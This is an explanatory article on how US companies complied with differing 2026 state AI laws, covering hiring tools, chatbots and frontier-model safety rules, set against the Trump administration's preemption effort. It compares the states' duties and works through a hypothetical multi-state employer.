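# How companies complied with conflicting state AI laws under the threat of federal preemption in 2026

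## Why did companies face state AI laws and federal threats at the same time?

In 2026, companies that built or used artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States had to follow many state laws, which varied widely. Some states required safety plans from the developers of the largest models. Others regulated chatbots, hiring software or the algorithms that health insurers use. Meanwhile, the administration of President Donald Trump tried to get many of these laws struck down in court, overridden by Congress or abandoned by the states. The dispute was still unresolved in early December 2026, and companies had spent the year deciding how much to invest in complying with rules that might not last.

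The dispute arose because Congress has passed no general statute on AI. Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead with New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition*, a law firm's note from March 2026, lists only one major federal law specifically about AI, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. That act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of being notified. Older laws on fraud and discrimination still applied to companies that used AI, but none specified how companies should test a hiring tool or what they should disclose about a chatbot.

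Congress considered blocking state AI laws without putting much in their place. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them, but the Senate rejected it that July by a nearly unanimous vote, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026). Lawmakers then left similar language out of the annual defense bill, and in the consultancy's view this second refusal led the administration to look for a way around Congress. Opposition had come from both parties. The Regulatory Review reported in *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026) that more than 280 state lawmakers signed a letter against any federal ban on state AI rules.

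The 2026 attempts at preemption got somewhat further, but not far. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Prominent members of both parties attacked it within days. In July they returned with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from developers of the most powerful models. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

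### How fast the states legislated

*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that states had enacted 109 AI laws and 28 data center laws by July 1, 2026. Babwah Brennen directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which keeps the same count every year, so the pace is easy to compare across years.

| | By July 1, 2025 | All of 2025 | By July 1, 2026 |
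|---|---|---|---|
| AI laws enacted | 121 | 159 | 109 |
| Data center laws enacted | 27 | 37 | 28 |
| States that enacted an AI law | 39 | 46 | 29 |

Far fewer states passed AI laws, though the total number of laws fell only slightly. Babwah Brennen thinks the federal threats may have contributed to the drop in states, but his figures don't show a clear pattern. Among states where one party holds the governorship and both legislative chambers, Republican states were only somewhat less likely to have passed an AI law (61%) than Democratic ones (69%).

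Broadband funding is a better test of whether federal threats deterred states, because Trump had threatened to withhold some of it from states with AI laws he considered onerous. If the threat worked, the states with the most to lose should have held back. The evidence that they did is weak, because it depends on how California is counted. States without a new AI law, including California, had an average of $920.9 million in broadband funding, compared with $742.2 million for states with one. But California was still in session and was widely expected to pass an AI law. Counting it among the states with a new law reverses the pattern, with averages of $779.6 million for states without one and $873.7 million for states with one. Ten of the 21 states without a new law were also still in session on July 1.

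Other evidence suggests that states did not generally retreat from regulating AI. State lawmakers introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, the policy director of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried as *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). But legislators shifted toward child safety and data centers, which Trump had said his proposed federal law would leave to the states, and away from broad bans on algorithmic discrimination (AI output that leads to worse decisions for some groups of people). Babwah Brennen adds that child safety and data centers would probably have drawn attention anyway.

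These totals are rough. Loeb & Loeb counted 44 states with at least one AI law in March 2026, while Babwah Brennen counted 46 that enacted one in 2025 alone, so they evidently counted different things. Totals are also a poor measure of burden, because one statute on hiring software can be a greater burden on a national employer than a dozen on political deepfakes.

### Whom the laws bind, and who enforces them

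State AI laws commonly distinguish developers, which build or substantially modify AI systems, from deployers, which use them on customers, applicants or employees. A software firm that sells a résumé-screening tool is a developer, and a retailer that screens applicants with it is a deployer. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both. The Texas law that took effect on January 1, 2026 covers both roles, and Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have placed a duty of reasonable care on each, as King & Spalding explained in *New State AI Laws are Effective on January 1, 2026* (2025). The distinction matters because a deployer may have to answer for a system it bought and cannot inspect.

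A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, usually enforces its AI laws and can investigate companies and take them to court. Voters elect this official in most states. In Texas, the attorney general can demand a description of an AI system, the types of data used to train it and the measures the company used to judge its performance. The president appoints the United States attorney general, who runs the federal Justice Department. The two offices were mostly on opposite sides of this dispute, with state attorneys general enforcing laws that the federal one had orders to challenge.

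Many state officials supported a federal role in AI policy. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to set up a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). The year before, 36 attorneys general had opposed a federal ban on state AI rules. These positions are compatible because Congress could ban state rules without setting any federal ones.

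### Who can make binding law

A company must obey the statutes Congress passes, but it must obey a federal agency's rules only where Congress has given the agency authority to act. Without that authority, an agency "literally has no power to act", in the Supreme Court's words, so it cannot displace state law; Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017) collects the cases. State legislatures can pass laws for their own states without federal permission. Courts interpret all these laws in the disputes that reach them, and a judge who finds a state law invalid can forbid the state to enforce it.

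Preemption occurs when valid federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, describes its forms. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate some matter. Preemption can also be implied, either because federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves the states no room, as with nuclear safety, or because a particular state rule conflicts with federal law. A conflict exists when nobody could obey both laws or when the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to do.

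In each of these forms, courts ask what Congress intended. They have often started by presuming that Congress did not mean to displace the states' ordinary powers over health, safety and welfare, although Adkins and colleagues show that the Supreme Court applies this presumption inconsistently. Congress had passed no general AI statute, so anyone arguing for preemption in 2026 had to find the necessary intent in an older law written for another purpose.

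An executive order has less legal force than a statute. It instructs the executive branch, and it can displace state law only if a statute or the president's constitutional powers support it. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a presidential memorandum could not override Texas law because it lacked that support.

An international court ruled that the United States must reconsider the convictions of 51 Mexican nationals because the police had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. Texas had a rule against reopening cases on grounds that the defendant should have raised earlier. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum instructing state courts to carry out the international ruling anyway. José Ernesto Medellín, one of the 51, relied on the memorandum, but Texas's highest criminal court rejected his claim. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Texas. The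 majority held that neither the international judgment nor the president's memorandum was federal law that could preempt the Texas rule, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Can the President Compel Domestic Enforcement of an International Tribunal's Judgment?* The dissenters would have enforced the judgment based on the treaties behind it.

Bush could at least cite treaties, and he was acting in foreign affairs, where presidents usually have their strongest claims to authority. A president who told Texas to stop enforcing an AI law would have a weaker legal claim.

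In Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Trump aimed to replace a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" with one "minimally burdensome" national policy. He argued that the patchwork hurt start-ups and put the United States at a disadvantage in a race with its adversaries. He directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and put financial pressure on the states, and he told his advisers to draft a preemption statute for Congress. The order itself does not cancel any state law or excuse companies from obeying one.

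Supporters and critics disagreed about how much the federal government could achieve on this basis. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, suggested that it could override state AI laws through its authority over interstate commerce. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a nonprofit, replied that states regulate interstate commerce "all the time". Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wrote that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. *Trump Takes Aim at State Regulation of AI*, an article in the insurance agents' magazine IA Magazine, said the order gave the Justice Department no new powers and was unlikely to change the outcome of any lawsuit. That seems legally correct, but it doesn't settle how many lawsuits the department would bring or how states would react to the prospect of one.

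### The company's choice

A state could penalize a company directly. Most of the federal pressure, by contrast, fell on the states, through lawsuits and threats to their funding, and a company felt it only as doubt about whether a given law would survive. (One possible exception was a theory at the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, that a state law might push companies into deceiving the public.)

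A company therefore had to decide whether to comply with a state law before it knew whether the courts would uphold it. It could spend money complying with a law that a court later struck down, or face penalties for ignoring one that the courts upheld.

Suppose that complying with one state's law costs $300,000, and that ignoring it would bring $3 million in penalties if the law survives and the state enforces it. Complying then costs less on average if the chance of paying those penalties is above one in ten. Real companies didn't have such numbers. King & Spalding told clients that the order "casts doubt on the enforceability" of state AI laws and left the question to the courts, while Gibson Dunn, in *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws*, thought the agencies were unlikely to find a legal basis for broad preemption. The likely penalty was also hard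 to estimate because the newest laws had little or no enforcement history.

Companies could not really wait for the conflict to be resolved. Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025, and several of the state laws took effect three weeks later, before the Commerce Department was due to name the laws it considered onerous.

The simple version of the choice probably overstates how much compliance work would be wasted. Loeb & Loeb argued that some form of AI regulation would outlast the uncertainty, and that a company that dropped its compliance work might pay more to rebuild it than to maintain it. The simple version also leaves out the money companies could lose when a legislature changes a law. Colorado's legislature replaced the state's AI Act less than seven weeks before it was due to take effect, and before any court had ruled on it. Companies that had prepared early had to work out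 which parts of that work still applied. Federal policymakers also had trouble keeping up. Sequeira noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) that a federal proposal in July singled out the Colorado law after its repeal.

### Timeline, December 2025 to December 2026

Most of the federal dates come from Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The July 23 entry comes from Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), and the August entry comes from Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

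- December 11, 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14365.
- January 1, 2026: AI laws in California, Texas and Illinois take effect.
- January 9, 2026: The Justice Department sets up its AI Litigation Task Force.
- March 20, 2026: The White House publishes its recommendations for a federal AI law.
- April 2026: xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department challenge Colorado's AI Act in court.
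- May 14, 2026: Colorado's governor signs a replacement for the act.
- July 1, 2026: The Federal Trade Commission votes to seek comment on a policy statement about AI.
- July 23, 2026: Members of the House introduce the FRONTIER Act.
- August 2026: The Justice Department backs xAI's lawsuit against a Minnesota AI law.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats win control of the House, effective January 2027.
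- November 19, 2026: Representative Trahan publishes an outline of the FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws stand.

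## What did the state laws require of companies that use AI, and where did they conflict?

Most companies covered by state AI laws are deployers, which means they buy AI systems rather than build them. They use the software to rank job applicants, price loans or answer customers' questions. Their best-known duties on automated decisions come from laws in Colorado, California, Illinois and Texas, and from a New York City ordinance on hiring tools. Other laws cover chatbots.

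### Colorado

Colorado's law is the broadest of these. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers anyone doing business in the state who uses an automated decision tool in a consequential decision, meaning one about education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. It has no general exemption for small companies, and it protects employees and job applicants as well as customers. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and does not apply to earlier decisions.

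Colorado's legislature passed a narrower law to replace the state's 2024 AI Act. The old act regulated "high-risk" AI systems, while the new one focuses on transparency, documentation and consumer rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law firm noted in May that xAI's pending lawsuit could still delay the new law's start date.

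A company's duties depend on whether the tool's output "materially influences" the decision. To do so, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. A tool can meet this test even if a person makes the final decision. The law excludes software that only summarizes or organizes information for a human reader. It also excludes general-purpose chatbots if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and the provider's usage policy forbids that use. A recruiter who asks such a chatbot to rank applicants would probably lose that exclusion, because the recruiter intends to use the ranking in hiring.

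Before using a covered tool, the deployer must tell people about it. A prominent public notice near the point of interaction, such as a link on an application page, is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send them a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's part in it. The deployer must also explain how to find out the tool's name, version and developer, and the kinds of personal data it used.

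That person can then ask how to correct wrong data and request a human review, which the deployer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision. They must look at the underlying evidence and may not simply default to the tool's output. The right to correction covers facts but not scores, predictions or opinions. For three years after each decision, deployers must keep records showing that they complied.

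Developers have to give deployers the information needed to do this, including the tool's intended uses, known limitations, categories of training data, and instructions for human review. The law also voids most contract terms that would make one party pay for the other's discriminatory use of a tool.

Some industries get easier terms. Insurers subject to Colorado's existing law on insurance algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Hospitals and other organizations covered by the federal health privacy law are mostly exempt, except as employers. Lenders can put the information Colorado requires into the notices they already send under federal credit law.

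The legislature left important details to the state attorney general, who has to adopt rules by January 1, 2027. He published a draft on August 11. Byte Back (2026) reported that the draft would extend duties to midstream developers and set standards for material influence, explanations after adverse outcomes, and human review. His office also asked for comments on how to divide responsibility when an outside vendor operates the tool, according to Ogletree Deakins (2026), an employment law firm. The public hearing was set for October 26, which left him about two months to finalize the rules, so companies that wanted to be ready on time had to start preparing from the draft.

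### California

California's rules cover many of the same topics but apply to fewer tools. They are part of the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), which apply to companies covered by the state's privacy act, mainly those with annual revenue above roughly $26.6 million and those that trade heavily in personal data. The regulations took effect on January 1, 2026, but companies have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

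That part applies only when a tool makes a "significant decision" without human involvement. According to National Law Review, significant decisions are those that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or pay, or health care. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A manager who approves a list of rejections without reading it does not meet this standard.

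A company that uses a covered tool must give people a notice before it processes their data. The notice must explain the specific purpose, how the tool works, what kinds of data affect its output, and how the company would make decisions about people who opt out. If a person opts out after the tool has started processing their data, the company has 15 business days to stop.

An employer doesn't have to offer job applicants the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. It also doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it uses a hiring tool solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, as long as the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers tools that an employer uses solely to assign work or set pay. An employer relying on any of these exceptions must still give the notice and, when someone asks, explain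 the tool's logic and its output about that person.

National Law Review reports that California considered requiring a notice after an adverse decision but dropped the idea. A rejected applicant in California therefore has to request an explanation, while one in Colorado should get a basic explanation automatically.

California, unlike Colorado, also requires a risk assessment. Before a company starts using the tool, it must weigh the risks to people's privacy against the benefits. For uses that began before 2026, the assessment is due by December 31, 2027. An executive must attest to the agency, under penalty of perjury, that the company did its assessments. The first filings are due by April 1, 2028.

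Colorado's law also covers several kinds of data that California's automated-decision rules exempt (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026), so a data inventory made for California may not be enough for Colorado.

California's civil rights rules also regulate hiring tools. Since October 1, 2025, they have explicitly applied the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems and required employers to keep the related data for four years. That month, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have broadly required employers to give notice when they use AI, according to Ogletree Deakins.

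### Illinois

Illinois regulates AI in employment through House Bill 3773, which amended the state's Human Rights Act and took effect on January 1, 2026. The law covers recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal and other employment decisions. Employers may not use AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and they may not use zip codes as a proxy for such a group (Inside Privacy, 2026). They must also give notice that they use AI for these decisions.

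According to Burke Warren's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Withdraws Proposed AI in Employment Rules* (2026), Illinois's law on AI in employment applies to employers with as few as one employee in the state, and general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini count as AI.

Employers didn't know what the notice had to contain. The Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Artificial Intelligence in Employment (Public Act 103-0804)* (2026) announced draft rules on May 15. Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reported that the rules would require employers to describe how they use the technology and what kinds of data it uses. The department withdrew the draft on June 2, eight days before the scheduled hearing. Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) noted that employers still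 had to give notice and suggested that the withdrawn draft was still a useful guide to what the state might require.

It is also unclear who must receive the notice. Workforce Bulletin describes a duty to notify employees, while Burke Warren and Bloomberg Government include job applicants. Since the law covers recruitment and hiring, notifying applicants too is safer and adds little burden.

### New York City

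Under New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, before an employer uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city, it must have an independent bias audit from the past year and publish a summary of the results. None of the state laws, which are newer, requires this. The city has enforced its law since July 2023.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Suppose the tool selects 200 of 500 men (40%) and 120 of 400 women (30%). The auditor divides the women's rate by the men's, because the men's is higher, and gets an "impact ratio" of 0.75. The ordinance sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a poor result can publish it and keep using the tool without breaking the ordinance, though other discrimination laws still apply.

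Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and name the qualifications and characteristics it will assess. The notice must include instructions for requesting an alternative process or an accommodation, but the ordinance does not require employers to offer an alternative process.

The ordinance covers a tool only if its output substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The ordinance does not cover a score that a recruiter treats as one minor factor among several.

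### Texas

Texas requires the least of private companies. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 1, 2026, covers almost any company that does business in the state or develops or deploys an AI system there. It mostly bans specific conduct rather than prescribing a compliance process. It prohibits anyone from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, though an unequal effect alone does not prove that intent. It also prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage people to harm themselves or others, or to commit crimes.

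The Texas act requires only health care providers and government agencies to tell people they are dealing with AI. Its definition of a consumer excludes people acting in an employment context, but its ban on discrimination protects members of protected groups whether or not they are consumers. Texas employers therefore don't have to tell applicants that they are dealing with AI, but they still may not use a hiring tool to discriminate on purpose. The act also overrides local AI rules, so Houston or Austin could not pass an ordinance like New York City's.

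### Chatbots and AI-generated content

Colorado passed the other major 2026 law in this group, House Bill 26-1263, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require chatbot operators to estimate users' ages, disclose that the chatbot is not human, and have procedures for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Operators must protect teenagers from sexually explicit content and simulated emotional dependence, and they may not present a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services. They must also report to the state every year, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

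California and New York already had laws on companion chatbots, which are designed to hold humanlike, continuing conversations with a user. Both require operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that the companion is not human. California's, in effect since January 2026, requires reminders every three hours only for users the operator knows are minors. California's law also exempts bots used only for customer service, such as an ordinary retailer's help bot.

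Other disclosure laws apply more directly to ordinary businesses. Maine requires a business to disclose a chatbot if a reasonable consumer could mistake it for a person. Utah requires disclosure when a customer clearly asks, and requires some licensed professionals to disclose without being asked. California's AI Transparency Act requires generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users to embed hidden markers in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool for detecting this content. In 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start to August 2, 2026.

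### Extra duties

Many of the differences between these laws are extra duties. A company can do the audit that New York City requires and the risk assessment that California requires, and also explain adverse decisions as Colorado requires.

A company can also comply with most of the chatbot laws by following the most demanding rule everywhere, which adds some cost but does not break any of the other rules. Telling every user at the start that they are talking to a machine meets the basic disclosure duty in Maine, Utah and Colorado, even though the duty applies in different circumstances in each state. An operator of companion chatbots can meet both New York's and California's reminder requirements by reminding all users every three hours.

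### Different definitions

The laws also differ in which tools they cover and what makes using those tools unlawful. These differences are harder to manage because a company can't tell what the laws require of it from the software alone.

| Law | Binds from | What brings a tool within the law | Is an unequal effect unlawful under this law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | January 1, 2027 | Output materially influences a consequential decision | Leaves this to existing discrimination law |
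| California privacy rules | January 1, 2027, for automated decisions | Tool makes a significant decision without human involvement | Leaves this to existing discrimination law |
| Illinois HB 3773 | January 1, 2026 | Employer uses AI in a listed employment decision | Yes, if it amounts to discrimination |
| New York City Local Law 144 | July 2023 (enforcement) | Output substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion | No, but the employer must publish the audit results |
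| Texas AI governance act | January 1, 2026 | Company develops or deploys an AI system | Not without intent |

The laws differ most in how they treat AI tools whose output a person reviews. Suppose a recruiter reads every application carefully but also sees an AI-generated score that often affects the choice. Colorado's law covers the score. California's automated-decision rules don't, because a person is genuinely involved in the decision. Whether New York City's ordinance applies depends on how much weight the recruiter gives the score. Illinois has no such threshold. Its law defines AI as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations (Gage, Evans and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Proposes Rules on AI in Employment State Law*). Almost any modern screening software fits that definition.

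Texas defines AI in nearly the same words as Illinois but tests for discrimination very differently. An Illinois applicant could use the tool's impact ratio of 0.75 as evidence of a discriminatory effect. In Texas, the same ratio would not prove a violation without evidence of intent. New York City requires the employer to publish the ratio, so an employer that complies there may be publishing evidence for a claim in Illinois, at least if applicants in both places go through the same tool and the results are similar.

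### Could a company be unable to obey two of these laws?

Two laws strictly conflict only if obeying one means breaking the other. This is rare between states because each law mostly covers its own residents, jobs or customers, and a company can treat people in different places differently. A conflict can arise only when both laws govern the same decision, as when a Colorado resident applies for a job in Chicago with a company that does business in both states. Colorado's law covers her as a resident, and Illinois's law covers the hiring. Even then, the employer can obey both laws, because Colorado requires notice and an explanation, and Illinois requires notice and forbids discriminatory effects.

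Even the sharpest contrast, between Texas's test of intent and Illinois's test of effect, doesn't create a conflict. Texas doesn't penalize unequal effects alone, but it also doesn't protect an employer's right to use a tool that has them. An employer that meets the Illinois standard in Texas therefore breaks no Texas rule.

If an employer corrected a racial disparity in an AI hiring tool's results by raising Black applicants' scores because of their race, it might satisfy Illinois's rule on discriminatory effects but risk breaching the Texas ban on intentional discrimination. Illinois does not require that fix, however. The employer could instead drop the criterion that causes the gap, change the passing score for everyone or stop using the tool.

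Companies should be able to follow both Colorado's and California's rules on keeping records. Colorado requires them to keep records for at least three years, while California's privacy act bars companies from keeping personal data longer than reasonably necessary. But the California act also provides that its duties don't restrict a company's ability to comply with other federal, state or local laws.

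Colorado and California both let a company withhold trade secrets from the disclosures they require, so a company does not have to reveal in one state what it could protect in the other. Colorado also requires the company to tell the person that it has withheld them.

A company could comply with any two of these five laws at once. Some of the more than one hundred AI laws that states enacted in the first half of 2026 may still conflict, but these five suggest that the "patchwork" Trump complained of was mostly a problem of cost and unclear rules for ordinary deployers. The rules were especially unclear in Illinois, where employers had to give a notice whose required content nobody had defined.

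### One hiring tool in five places

A hypothetical retailer with 3,000 employees hires in Colorado, Illinois, California, Texas and New York City. In January 2027, it uses the same software in all five places to score résumés from 0 to 100. The software rejects anyone who scores below 60 before a recruiter sees the application. If no court has delayed Colorado's law, the retailer would have the following legal obligations.

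| Place | Notice | Assessment | Records | Appeal or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Before use, and within 30 days of a rejection | None | Three years after the decision | Correction of data; human review where commercially reasonable |
| California | Before processing; more detail on request | Privacy risk assessment | Assessment for at least five years; hiring data for four | Opt-out, unless an exception such as a human appeal applies |
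| Illinois | Notice of AI use, with no set content | None | No rule specific to AI | None specific to AI |
| New York City | Ten business days before use | Independent bias audit every year, with a published summary | Enough to support the audit | Instructions for requesting an alternative or accommodation |
| Texas | None | None | None specified | None specific to AI |

Ordinary employment laws on discrimination and record-keeping also apply. The withdrawn Illinois draft would have required employers to keep AI notices and records of AI use for four years, according to Ogletree Deakins.

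**Notice.** The retailer can use one notice in all five places. It would post the notice on its careers site at least ten business days before switching the tool on, and link to it prominently at the start of every application. New York City accepts a standing notice on the careers site, so individual applicants don't have to wait two weeks. The notice needs to describe the tool's purpose, data and output in the detail California requires, list the qualifications the tool assesses for New York City, and explain how to get more information for Colorado. This would very likely satisfy Illinois as well, since it goes beyond what the withdrawn draft is known to have required. Texas doesn't require this notice, but applicants there would receive it too.

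The retailer can use one human review process for appeals in both Colorado and California. Both states require a reviewer who understands the tool's output and has the authority to change the result. Colorado also requires the reviewer to be trained, look at the primary evidence and not default to the score. California also requires the reviewer to consider whatever the applicant submits. A process that meets both states' requirements gives Colorado applicants the review they are entitled to, and the retailer doesn't have to offer Californians an opt-out.

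The retailer could keep hiring records for four years in every state and its California risk assessments for longer. For each decision, it would need to keep the software version, the score, the notice in use and the result of any appeal. These records would also help it answer a demand from the Texas attorney general for information about the system.

Assessments are the hardest requirements to combine. New York City requires an independent auditor to calculate selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, while California requires the company itself to weigh privacy risks against benefits. A company can use the audit results in the discrimination part of its California assessment, but neither document can replace the other. California lets companies reuse an assessment prepared under another state's law if they add whatever is missing, but that won't help much here because neither Colorado's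 new law nor Illinois's requires one.

Only Colorado requires the retailer to send rejected applicants an explanation automatically. The retailer could send one to every rejected applicant in the country, which would be simpler to administer. But it would then have to answer questions and probably handle appeals from people with no legal right to either, so a separate letter for Colorado may be cheaper.

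Much of the retailer's compliance depends on its software vendor. California requires a business that supplies a decision tool trained on personal data to give the customer all the facts it has that the customer needs for a risk assessment. Colorado requires developers to provide what deployers need for their explanations. One set of vendor documents could meet both requirements, and the retailer would be wise to get it before signing the contract.

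The retailer could also reduce its duties by changing how it uses the score. If a trained recruiter analyzed every application and could overrule the software, California's notice, opt-out and access rules for automated decisions would no longer apply. New York City's ordinance might also stop applying if the score carried less weight than another criterion. The retailer would still have its duties under Colorado's and Illinois's laws. If it included its Californian applicants' race in a bias audit, it would also still have to do a risk assessment of that use, because California treats race as sensitive personal information.

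## How did developers of the most powerful models handle three state regimes?

Three other state laws apply to the few companies that train the most powerful AI models: California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315. The laws require them to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents to the state. Developers spent 2026 complying with California's law, the only one in force that year, and preparing for the other two, which take effect on January 1, 2027.

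The three laws are very similar. New York's was originally much harsher than California's, but the state rewrote it in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the rewrite cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. It also adopted California's definition of a large developer. Illinois passed its law in May by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Trump's executive order, issued more than five months earlier, evidently didn't deter either party in Illinois.

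### Which developers the laws cover

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, including later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, even if it never finishes.

Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. A start-up with $80 million in revenue that trained a frontier model would have to publish basic facts about the model and report safety incidents, but it would not have to publish a safety framework, register or hire an auditor. The main fines in all three laws apply only to large developers, so the start-up could break the reporting rule without facing those fines.

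Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger, because a developer that built an equally capable model with less of it would fall outside all three laws. California's legislature seems to have anticipated this problem. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law, directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend whether to update the definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027. If California changed its threshold and the other states did not, the three laws would no longer cover the same models.

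### What developers must publish and file

The central duty is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how the company manages catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does certain things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

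The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

None of the laws sets a limit on how much risk a model may pose. Each developer writes its own rules, and the state can fine it for breaking them, which gives developers a reason to promise little. The California and New York framework requirements differ in wording, though Morrison Foerster described them as identical. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the rewritten New York act requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one (New York State Assembly, 2026). A vague framework might therefore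 pass in California and fail in New York.

Developers must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, covering basics such as its intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators took part. Developers can use a system card, the technical document they often release with a model, if it contains this information.

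| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | From January 1, 2028 |
| Report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with machine-readable summaries |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
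| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from January 1, 2028 |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that could owe it. A developer that operates unregistered in New York owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its unpaid share of the state's costs. Fines alone would probably not persuade a large developer to comply if complying were expensive.

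### Whistleblowers and audits

California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a danger or a violation of the law. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees would have to rely on more general laws. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law.

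Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company. They must update the employee on the investigation every month and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except those accused in a report. In California, an employee who sues need only show that whistleblowing contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway.

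New York's act has no section protecting employees from retaliation, but a developer that follows California's rules for its whole workforce is at no disadvantage in New York. Doing so would also help it comply in a fourth state, Connecticut, whose SB 5 adopted comparable protections with the same thresholds, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. SB 5's ban on retaliation took effect on October 1, 2026.

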